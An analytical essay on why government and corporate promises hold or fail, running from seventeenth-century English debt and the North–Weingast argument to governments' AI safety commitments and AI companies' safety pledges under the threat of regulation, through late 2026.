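In 1617, James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and made the lenders renew it year after year. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 without the lenders' agreement and repaid them only in 1628.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed James II, held the Crown to its promises by ending its power to act alone. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. The Crown also lost its independent sources of money and its power to dismiss judges who ruled against it. A monarch who ignored the new rules risked being removed, as James had been.

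Reputation had not been enough to restrain earlier kings. A king fighting for survival cared little what lenders would think of him in ten years. In the repeated game described earlier, war lowered δ, the weight he gave the future. Kings also cheated their lenders when they found new ones. North and Weingast give the example of Edward I, who confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

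The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, roughly 40% of national output. The government paid 14% interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693, but only 3% on one in 1731. North and Weingast argue that borrowing could not have grown so much while rates fell unless lenders thought the government had become more trustworthy.

Parliament could have cheated lenders too, but only with the cooperation of others. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts could rule against either. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policies are more stable when there are more veto players and they disagree more. North and Weingast concede that the check on Parliament weakened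 later in the eighteenth century, as the Crown lost power.

Historians and economists have disputed this account. The 14% loan dates from five years after the revolution, so the fall to 3% happened entirely under the new constitution. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688, and that wars pushed them up. Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, found no sign in the returns on land that property became more secure after the revolution, and he thinks it had been secure long before.

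Stasavage (2003), in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State*, argues that the government's promises were more credible when the Whigs, the party closest to its creditors, controlled Parliament. If he is right, a veto protects a promise only while the veto holder wants the government to keep it.

### What lenders can do to a country that defaults

Creditors can't seize a defaulting country's assets the way a bank can repossess a house, so *The Pure Theory of Country Risk* (Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz, 1986) treats enforcement as the central problem of international lending. *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) had already offered a solution based on reputation. In its model, a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, and if it defaults, nobody lends to it again. The country will therefore repay as long as future access to credit is worth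 more to it than the money it owes, and lenders who understand this won't let the debt exceed that value.

As with a company's reputation, the threat of losing lenders' trust is much weaker if that trust soon returns, and lenders often do come back. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Borensztein and Panizza, 2009) estimated that a default raised a country's borrowing costs by about 4 percentage points in the following year and 2.5 points the year after, with no clear effect after that. But lenders seem to distinguish between defaults. *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2013) found that countries that imposed larger losses on creditors waited longer to borrow again and paid more when they did.

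Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff raised a more basic objection in 1989. A country that defaults can invest abroad the money it would have paid its creditors and draw on it in bad years, so it no longer needs the loans it has lost. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff suggest that creditors may also be able to impose sanctions that disrupt a defaulter's trade, and that reputation and sanctions probably each explain some repayment. Cole and Kehoe defend the role of reputation by arguing that a default can also damage a government's other relationships. Their model can support large debts when reputation extends to those relationships.

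Eight American states defaulted on their debts in the 1840s. Foreign creditors couldn't sue the states, and could hardly restrict one state's trade without confronting the whole country. Mississippi repudiated its bonds and never paid, but *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (English, 1996) found that most of the states repaid anyway, apparently because they wanted to borrow again.

This mechanism works only if the government wants someone's future cooperation. Governments want creditors to lend to them again, and creditors notice a missed payment immediately. When a government promises its own citizens that it will reduce some danger, there is no lender to refuse its next request, and citizens may not know for years whether it kept the promise.

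### What voters do to leaders who back down

George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" in 1988. He agreed to raise taxes in 1990 and lost the presidency in 1992. A recession and a strong third candidate also hurt him, so it is hard to say how much the broken promise contributed to his defeat.

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public promise and then backing out. The idea comes from research on threats of war. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, backing down does a leader more political damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who fears this damage is less likely to back down, and the other side knows it. Fearon concluded that democracies should be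 able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to test whether people disapprove of leaders who break their word. More than 1,000 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out. In the other, he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invader won either way, so the versions differed only in whether the president had broken his word. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he had. It rose further if he had gone beyond threats before backing down.

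The experiment isolates the effect of inconsistency, but real leaders can explain themselves and voters have other concerns. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters also cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's words. The paper found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it.

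The historical record may understate the effect, because leaders who expect a severe backlash avoid making empty threats. But the study suggests that audience costs protect a promise best when voters still want what the leader promised. They offer much less protection to a promise that is unpopular or that would benefit only people voting thirty years from now.

### Suing the government

Governments can let people sue them for breach of contract, and a court may award damages even if a new law has made the contract impossible to perform. The leading American example comes from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of thrifts, which took deposits and made mortgage loans, had failed, and the federal insurer couldn't afford to close them all and repay their depositors. Instead, regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones.

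A buyer took on a failed thrift's debts, which far exceeded its assets. In return, regulators let the buyer record the shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill" and count it towards the capital it had to hold. Congress banned the practice in 1989. Three of the thrifts created by these deals sued. Regulators had seized two of them for having too little capital, and the third had survived by raising private money.

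In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the US Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that the government owed damages to three savings and loans after Congress barred the accounting treatment that regulators had promised them. The government argued that its agencies couldn't bargain away Congress's power to make law. Justice Souter, in the main opinion, replied that Congress was still free to change the rules, but the contracts made the government responsible for the losses if it did. He warned that excusing the government would also make it harder for the government to make contracts, since people would be less willing to rely on its word.

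Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, thought that almost any contract about future conduct could be described this way. He presumed that governments don't ordinarily agree to limit their own lawmaking powers, but found that the government had unmistakably done so here. On either view, someone who relied only on a speech or an ordinary statute would be in a much weaker position than the thrifts, which had taken on large debts in exchange for a specific promise.

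The damages also took a long time. In 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law, an appeals court upheld an award of about $381 million to Glendale Federal, one of the three.

The United States had promised to repay some of its bonds in gold coin of a fixed value. In 1933 Congress cancelled these gold clauses, and the government then devalued the dollar. In Perry v. United States (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise in this way, but awarded the bondholder nothing because he hadn't shown that he had lost any buying power. Because the government can be sued only with its consent, Congress was then able to block further lawsuits over the gold clauses by withdrawing that consent.

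### How often parties keep their election pledges

In 31 of 33 countries covered by an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises (cited in a manuscript of *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016).

Thomson and colleagues (2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges that were specific enough to test, from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, and in some cases well over 80%. In the United States, the president's party at least partly fulfilled more than 60% on average.

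Parties that governed alone kept the most promises. Fulfilment was highest in the UK, Canada, Sweden, Spain and Portugal, where one party often governs alone, and lower in countries that coalitions usually govern, such as Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Thomson and colleagues report in their manuscript that a coalition party was more likely to keep a promise if it held the post of prime minister or if one of its partners had made a similar promise. The ideological distance between partners made no difference.

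Dividing power helps a government keep promises to leave things as they are but makes it harder to keep promises of change. North and Weingast found that sharing power made the English government's promises more reliable. The lenders of the 1690s wanted the government to go on paying what it had already agreed to pay, and a veto could protect those payments. But most election pledges are promises to change something, so anyone with a veto can stop a party from keeping them.

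The researchers found that parties outside government also saw some of their pledges fulfilled, though fewer than governing parties did, partly because their rivals had promised the same things or adopted popular ideas. The fulfilment rate for governing parties therefore overstates how much the promises themselves achieved. It is also weak evidence of whether a later government keeps what an earlier one has done, because a party that passes the law it promised has kept its pledge even if its successor repeals the law a year later.

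### Do treaties change what states do?

Treaties should be better at binding later governments, because they commit the state and not just the party in power. But a high rate of compliance may only mean that states sign treaties they would have followed anyway. Research on Responsible Care and ISO 14001 faced the same problem, because the companies that chose to join differed from those that didn't.

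Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions by accepting Article VIII of its founding agreement. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions, even after she accounted for their economic circumstances. She concluded that the legal commitment made a difference, because breaking it would damage a country's reputation with markets and other governments.

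Von Stein (2005) objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the countries that signed were already different from those that didn't. The IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the obligation, so those that accepted may have been the ones already determined to keep payments free. She used a statistical model to try to account for such hidden differences and found that the commitment itself had little effect.

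Simmons and Hopkins replied the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can attract states already inclined to cooperate and still restrain them afterwards. They questioned the assumptions behind von Stein's model, matched signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, and again found that the treaty had an effect. But matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure, and von Stein's objection was about unmeasured differences.

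*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that accepting Article VIII made restrictions less likely even after a country's government had moved away politically from the one that accepted it. This is the best evidence of the three that a treaty can hold a government to a promise it might not have made itself. However, Article VIII is an unusually favourable case, because the IMF regularly checks what its members do and investors may leave a country that breaks the rule. A treaty without such monitoring or market pressure may do less.

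### From speeches to constitutions

A government can make a promise more or less durable by choosing its legal form. The table lists the main forms in the United States, from easiest to hardest to make.

| Form of promise | Who can reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The speaker | At once |
| Joint declaration with other states | Any signatory, for itself | At once, with no legal step |
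| Executive order | The president or a successor | Within a day |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house without the president's agreement | Usually months, sometimes days |
| Treaty | In practice, the president, if the treaty allows withdrawal | Often six months or a year after giving notice |
| Constitution | Normally two-thirds of each house and three-quarters of the states | Usually years; about 100 days at the fastest |

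A treaty can be easier for a US president to undo than a statute, even though two-thirds of senators must approve it. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later. Repealing a statute would have required a majority in both houses, and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

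The legal forms a promise can take also differ between countries. Britain has no single constitutional document that takes priority over ordinary law, which is why Parliament could so easily abandon its promise about election dates. A court can strike down an executive order or a statute. A government can also leave a promise formally in place but refuse to fund or enforce it, which requires no vote.

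### The cost of a durable promise

Making a promise harder to break also makes it harder to correct. The United States wrote Prohibition into its constitution in 1919 and did not repeal it until December 1933, years after many Americans had concluded that the ban on alcohol was feeding organised crime. Congress could have repealed an ordinary law much sooner.

Adding veto players makes a good promise harder to break, but also makes a bad one harder to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each institution has a 30% chance of wanting to break a good promise for short-term reasons. If one institution can act alone, the chance of a break is 30%, but if three must agree and they decide independently, it falls to 0.3³, or about 3%. Now suppose the promise has turned out to be a mistake, and each institution has an 80% chance of recognising this. One institution acting alone would correct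 it 80% of the time, while three would all agree to do so only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time.

The two extra vetoes therefore prevent about 27 bad reversals in every 100 cases where the promise is sound, and block about 29 good reversals in every 100 cases where it isn't. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the vetoes are worth having only if the promise is at least slightly more likely than not to stay sound. A promise to repay a loan easily meets that condition, but a detailed promise about a fast-changing technology might not. In practice the gain would be smaller, because one party often controls several institutions, so they don't decide independently.

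Governments have found ways to make binding promises and still change policy later. The rule in *Winstar* left Congress free to correct a policy as long as it compensated those to whom the government had made a specific promise. A notice period for withdrawal, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, gives others time to prepare. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members adjust the promise itself. They try to agree by consensus on changes to the limits for chemicals it already covers, but can adopt them by a two-thirds vote if that fails. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification, and governments have used the procedure repeatedly to speed up the phase-out as the science improved and substitutes became available.

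## How long have governments' AI safety commitments lasted?

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. The European Union's AI Act is still in force, but the EU postponed part of it less than a week before that part was due to apply. Britain's governing party promised binding rules in 2024 but has not yet introduced a bill. Governments have been better at keeping promises to run testing institutes and hold meetings, neither of which puts duties on companies.

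### The American order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, the order set out principles for governing AI, told agencies to study the risks, and included protections for workers and consumers. It also required developers to give the government information about the safety of their models.

That last requirement was a legal duty, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and report how they protected its weights and what their red-teaming had found. The threshold was about five times the computation that outsiders estimated was used to train GPT-4, so the duty was mainly aimed at models that did not exist yet. In September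 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule.

After Donald Trump won the election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that he had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and 448 days after Biden had signed it. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with a long list of other Biden orders, on the general ground that Biden had filled the government with "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". Trump didn't give a reason specific to AI until three days later, when he said in a second order that existing policies were holding back American innovation.

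Congress had no say when Biden issued his executive order on AI or when Trump revoked it. Because Biden had also used emergency economic powers, Trump had to report the revocation to Congress. He did so eight weeks after revoking the order, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The duty to share safety test results also ended, as KSL reported. The federal government has not replaced it, since the vetting process under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary.

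### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. No law established it, so Trump could have closed it as easily as he revoked the order. He kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

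The centre's voluntary testing of models has continued since the mandatory reporting ended. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let the centre test their models before release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the government can see a model's underlying capabilities.

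But the public now learns much less from these tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

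In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry, which outsiders could not detect without published reports.

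The centre also has little influence over decisions. According to Transformer, it was only peripherally involved when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it seems to have tested the technology days earlier. Neither the government nor the companies have to act on the centre's findings.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, up from $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. A statute would make the centre harder to close, but the centre's work wouldn't become public again unless Congress also required it to publish.

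### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a regulation, the EU's closest equivalent to a statute. The duties it imposes were to take effect in stages. In 2026 the EU changed some of the dates through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
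| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| European Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. It said that companies couldn't reasonably comply because the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready, and many countries hadn't appointed the authorities that would supervise the companies. The standards were late, but the heads of more than 40 European companies had also called for a two-year pause that July, and the American government disliked the Act. As with a company that revises its safety framework, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change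 was due to evidence and how much to pressure.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both had to approve the Commission's proposed change. If either had refused, the original dates would have stood. The process took just over eight months. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported, six days before most of the high-risk duties had been due to apply.

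The EU has kept to its timetable for regulating the most dangerous models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU postponed the rules that protect job applicants and borrowers, but not these, which are the part of the Act most like the companies' own safety pledges.

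A proposed law is a much less secure commitment than one already passed. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It could do this without a vote in Parliament.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won the British general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government weakened the promise within two weeks. In the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that people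 expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in autumn 2025. Neither had appeared by March 2026.

The UK government originally planned a short bill requiring companies to let its AI institute test their models. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025, says the government delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then planned a broader bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright, over which ministers were already in dispute with musicians and other artists. The broader scope was likely to bring the bill more opponents. Six months later, LabourList said that other priorities had held up the bill.

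Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the bill in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence, with a second reading due on 13 November. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He said Britain would use its year leading the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the group to sign it in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has asked companies to be transparent and responsible. The compact differs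 from a promised bill because he can't make other countries sign it, whereas a government with a large majority in the House of Commons could introduce its bill whenever it chose.

Labour hasn't withdrawn the promise or missed a deadline, because the manifesto gave no date and the next election could be as late as 2029. But 29 months is long enough to show that the promise has had little effect on what the government does, especially since the original bill was narrow and ministers already had an institute to do the testing.

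That institute has lasted much better than the plan to give it legal powers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and continued to fund it under both Starmer and Burnham. Its budget is roughly six to eight times that of the American centre, according to estimates from Transformer and the Associated Press. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

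### What governments promised each other

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on identifying the risks of frontier AI, to support shared research and to meet again. They largely kept these promises. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and a scientific report commissioned at Bletchley appeared in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. But the promises were modest, because the declaration didn't require any country to regulate a company or stop a dangerous model.

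The commitments governments made in Seoul in May 2024 had mixed results. Ten countries and the EU said they would build a network of AI safety institutes, which first met that November and still exists under a new name. Twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and were supposed to work on proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit produced no thresholds, and its main declaration was about making AI inclusive and sustainable.

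The United States and Britain didn't sign even the Paris summit's declaration on AI, although 61 countries did, including China, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Vice-President J. D. Vance warned the summit that regulation could hold AI back. Britain had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text said too little about national security and how global governance would work. The work promised at Seoul had lost the support of the United States, the most important country, although declining to sign the declaration didn't itself break an earlier promise.

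The thresholds were still missing in September 2026. On the 21st, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 22 of them published a statement, available as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories included the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement didn't say what the thresholds should be.

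The General Assembly didn't adopt this statement, although people sometimes call it a UN declaration. It isn't binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France weren't among the first signatories. It contains few promises that anyone could break, because the leaders mostly say what companies and other governments should do. The next day Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

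President Macron of France obtained somewhat firmer promises at a meeting on 9 November, which ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common public archive and to strengthen their warnings about serious incidents. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The archive commitment is easier to verify than a promise to cooperate, because an outsider could check whether the archive exists. Any government that joined while keeping all its test results secret, as the US government has done since June, would be in breach from the start.

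The United States and China have negotiated separately, holding their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, which relays a Chinese state broadcaster's report, the two sides exchanged views on the technology's risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. There doesn't seem to have been a second round before Biden left office, but he and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

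Trump and Xi started again at their September 2026 meeting, where they agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two countries to share methods for testing models before release. He said this on 10 November, a week before a planned meeting in Shenzhen meant to advance the dialogue. The alert channel may last because each country would benefit from early warning of an accident in the other. But it depends on the two leaders' goodwill, and either could stop using it without telling anyone.

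### Did the more formal promises last longer?

The table arranges the main commitments roughly from the least to the most formal.

| Commitment | Form | State of the commitment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's binding rules (2024) | Manifesto and King's Speech | No bill after 29 months |
| Shared risk thresholds (2024) | Joint statement | No agreed thresholds |
| British institute (2023) | Administrative decision | Running and well funded |
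| American institute (2023) | Administrative decision | Running, but no longer publishing |
| Safety reporting to the US government (2023) | Executive order | Ended after 448 days |
| EU duties for general-purpose models (2024) | EU regulation | In force on schedule |
| EU duties for high-risk uses (2024) | EU regulation | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

No treaty deals specifically with the safety of frontier models. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. It is mainly about human rights and democracy, leaves out national security, and binds only countries that have ratified it.

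Statutes have so far protected safety rules better than executive orders. Trump ended the reporting duty that Biden had imposed with a signature on his first day in office, while the EU needed eight months and the consent of two institutions to delay part of its law. If Biden's duty had been a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so they would probably have needed at least seven more votes to end debate on a repeal.

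The two institutes don't fit this pattern. A minister could quickly reverse the administrative decisions they rest on, yet both have lasted three years and survived a change of governing party. They probably survived because they give officials advance knowledge of powerful models at little cost, and because companies have not fought them. Governments revoked the reporting duty, shelved the British bill and postponed the EU's high-risk rules, all of which put burdens on companies. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are the important exception, since they also burden companies but have not been withdrawn or postponed.

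These cases can't show how much the legal form mattered. If every commitment had an even chance of surviving, whatever its form, the order would still fall and the regulation survive a quarter of the time. The order also faced a harder test than the AI Act, because Trump opposed it when he became president, while the Commission has had the same president throughout. Governments may also write into law only the promises they already mean to keep, which was von Stein's objection to the research on treaties. Three years is also a short time. The EU's most important enforcement powers are only a few months old, and nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use them.

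### A change of policy or a breach of faith?

Trump's revocation of Biden's order was a lawful change of policy, and there is a good democratic argument that it was also legitimate. Elections let people replace a policy along with the government that made it. If Biden could have bound his successor by signing an order, voters who disliked the order could not have undone it by electing someone else. Trump and the Republican platform had also promised to repeal the order, so he would have broken a promise by keeping it. And unlike a government that inherits public debt, he owed no one repayment.

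This argument has limits. Few Americans probably chose a president for his views on reporting thresholds, so the mandate was weak, although the same is true of most policies. Being entitled to change a policy also doesn't make the change wise, particularly if a disaster would leave later voters unable to reverse it. The argument is also weaker for promises made to other countries. France and Japan had no vote in the American election, and they had some reason to think that the United States, not just the Biden administration, had made the promise at Seoul. Since the promise was a statement and not a treaty, they could fairly feel let down but couldn't claim that the United States had broken the law.

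The EU's delay is a little harder to defend, because the timetable was changed by much the same institutions that had set it. They did so openly, by the proper procedure and for a reason that was at least partly true. But companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 gained nothing over rivals that had waited. If the EU sets another deadline, more companies may decide to wait.

Britain's failure to write its promised AI bill comes closest to a breach of faith. Labour won office on a manifesto that promised the bill, and it has not faced an election since, so voters have not released it from the promise. It also still says AI is dangerous. A minister could argue that circumstances changed when Trump took office, since strict British rules might drive investment to America. But voters could judge that argument only if the government said plainly that it had dropped the promise.

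Trump was entitled to change what the American centre works on. But when his administration stopped it from publishing its reports and didn't explain why, voters lost some of the information they would need to decide whether his policy was working.

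## Do regulation and the threat of it make companies keep their pledges?

Companies often make mild pledges to avoid stricter laws. Research on the chemical industry suggests that the threat of such laws can improve companies' conduct, but a pledge that persuades lawmakers not to act also removes a reason to keep it. California and the European Union now legally require AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks, though the companies can still rewrite them.

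### Promising a little to avoid a lot

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why a company might cut pollution when no law requires it. In their model, companies first choose how much to cut. The people harmed by the pollution then decide whether to campaign for a law, which would require them to organise and lobby. If they go ahead, companies lobby too, and the government sets a mandatory standard. Companies can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution just enough that campaigning is no longer worth the effort.

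Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 100 to the public but cost the public 30 to campaign for. The public would gain 70 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign by making voluntary cuts worth slightly more than 70 to the public. If the law would cost companies 60 and the cuts cost them 35, they save 25 and the public also does slightly better. But if campaigning costs 90, cuts worth just over 10 are enough, so companies pledge less when the threat of a law is weaker.

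Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since people who are already organised can campaign more easily. Companies reduced their releases more where membership had grown. This supports the theory, but members of conservation groups can also boycott or embarrass a company, so the threat of regulation may not have been the only reason.

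The theory also assumes that voluntary programmes reduce demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A weak pledge made by a whole industry can therefore greatly reduce demand for stricter rules.

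### When the pledge removes the threat

In the model, companies cut pollution before the public decides whether to campaign. An AI company usually promises to do something later, such as test or delay an AI model. By then, the public may have stopped campaigning.

To continue the example, suppose a company has promised to spend 35 on safeguards next year. If it breaks the promise, outsiders notice with probability q. If they notice, lawmakers pass the strict law with probability r, which costs the company 60. Ignoring reputation, the company does better to keep its promise when:

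35 ≤ q × r × 60

For the company to keep its promise, the chance that outsiders discover a breach and lawmakers pass a new law must therefore be at least 58%. If outsiders are certain to notice but there is only a 40% chance that lawmakers will act, the company saves 35 by breaking its promise and expects to lose only 24.

A successful pledge lowers the threat of regulation, because campaigners move on to other issues and would have to organise again if they returned. Lawmakers could keep the threat high by passing a strict law in advance that takes effect only if companies break their pledge. Otherwise the threat depends on a government's promise to act, which it may not keep. Britain's government, for example, promised an AI bill but has not produced one.

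The first major AI pledges came with a threat of regulation. In July 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* paired the companies' promises with plans for an executive order and legislation. Biden issued the order, but Congress never passed a law to back up the pledges.

### Before and after 2025

The threat of federal regulation receded when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

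If the threat of regulation had been making companies keep their pledges, their conduct should have worsened when that threat weakened, and in some ways it did. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until about three weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without the usual safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge 13 months after Trump revoked the order.

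But competition also grew. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that matched one of OpenAI's best on many tests. Models were also becoming more dangerous, which made promises about dangerous models harder to keep. Companies might therefore have weakened those promises even if the order had survived.

Companies also weakened some commitments before the threat of regulation receded. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024, before the presidential election. Other conduct improved after the threat receded, when more companies published safety frameworks and Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use.

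The threat of regulation also never disappeared completely, because California, New York and the EU were preparing or applying their own rules. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. So a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the federal threat. A better test would compare promises that a law was about to cover with the same companies' other promises.

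### What the laboratories told lawmakers

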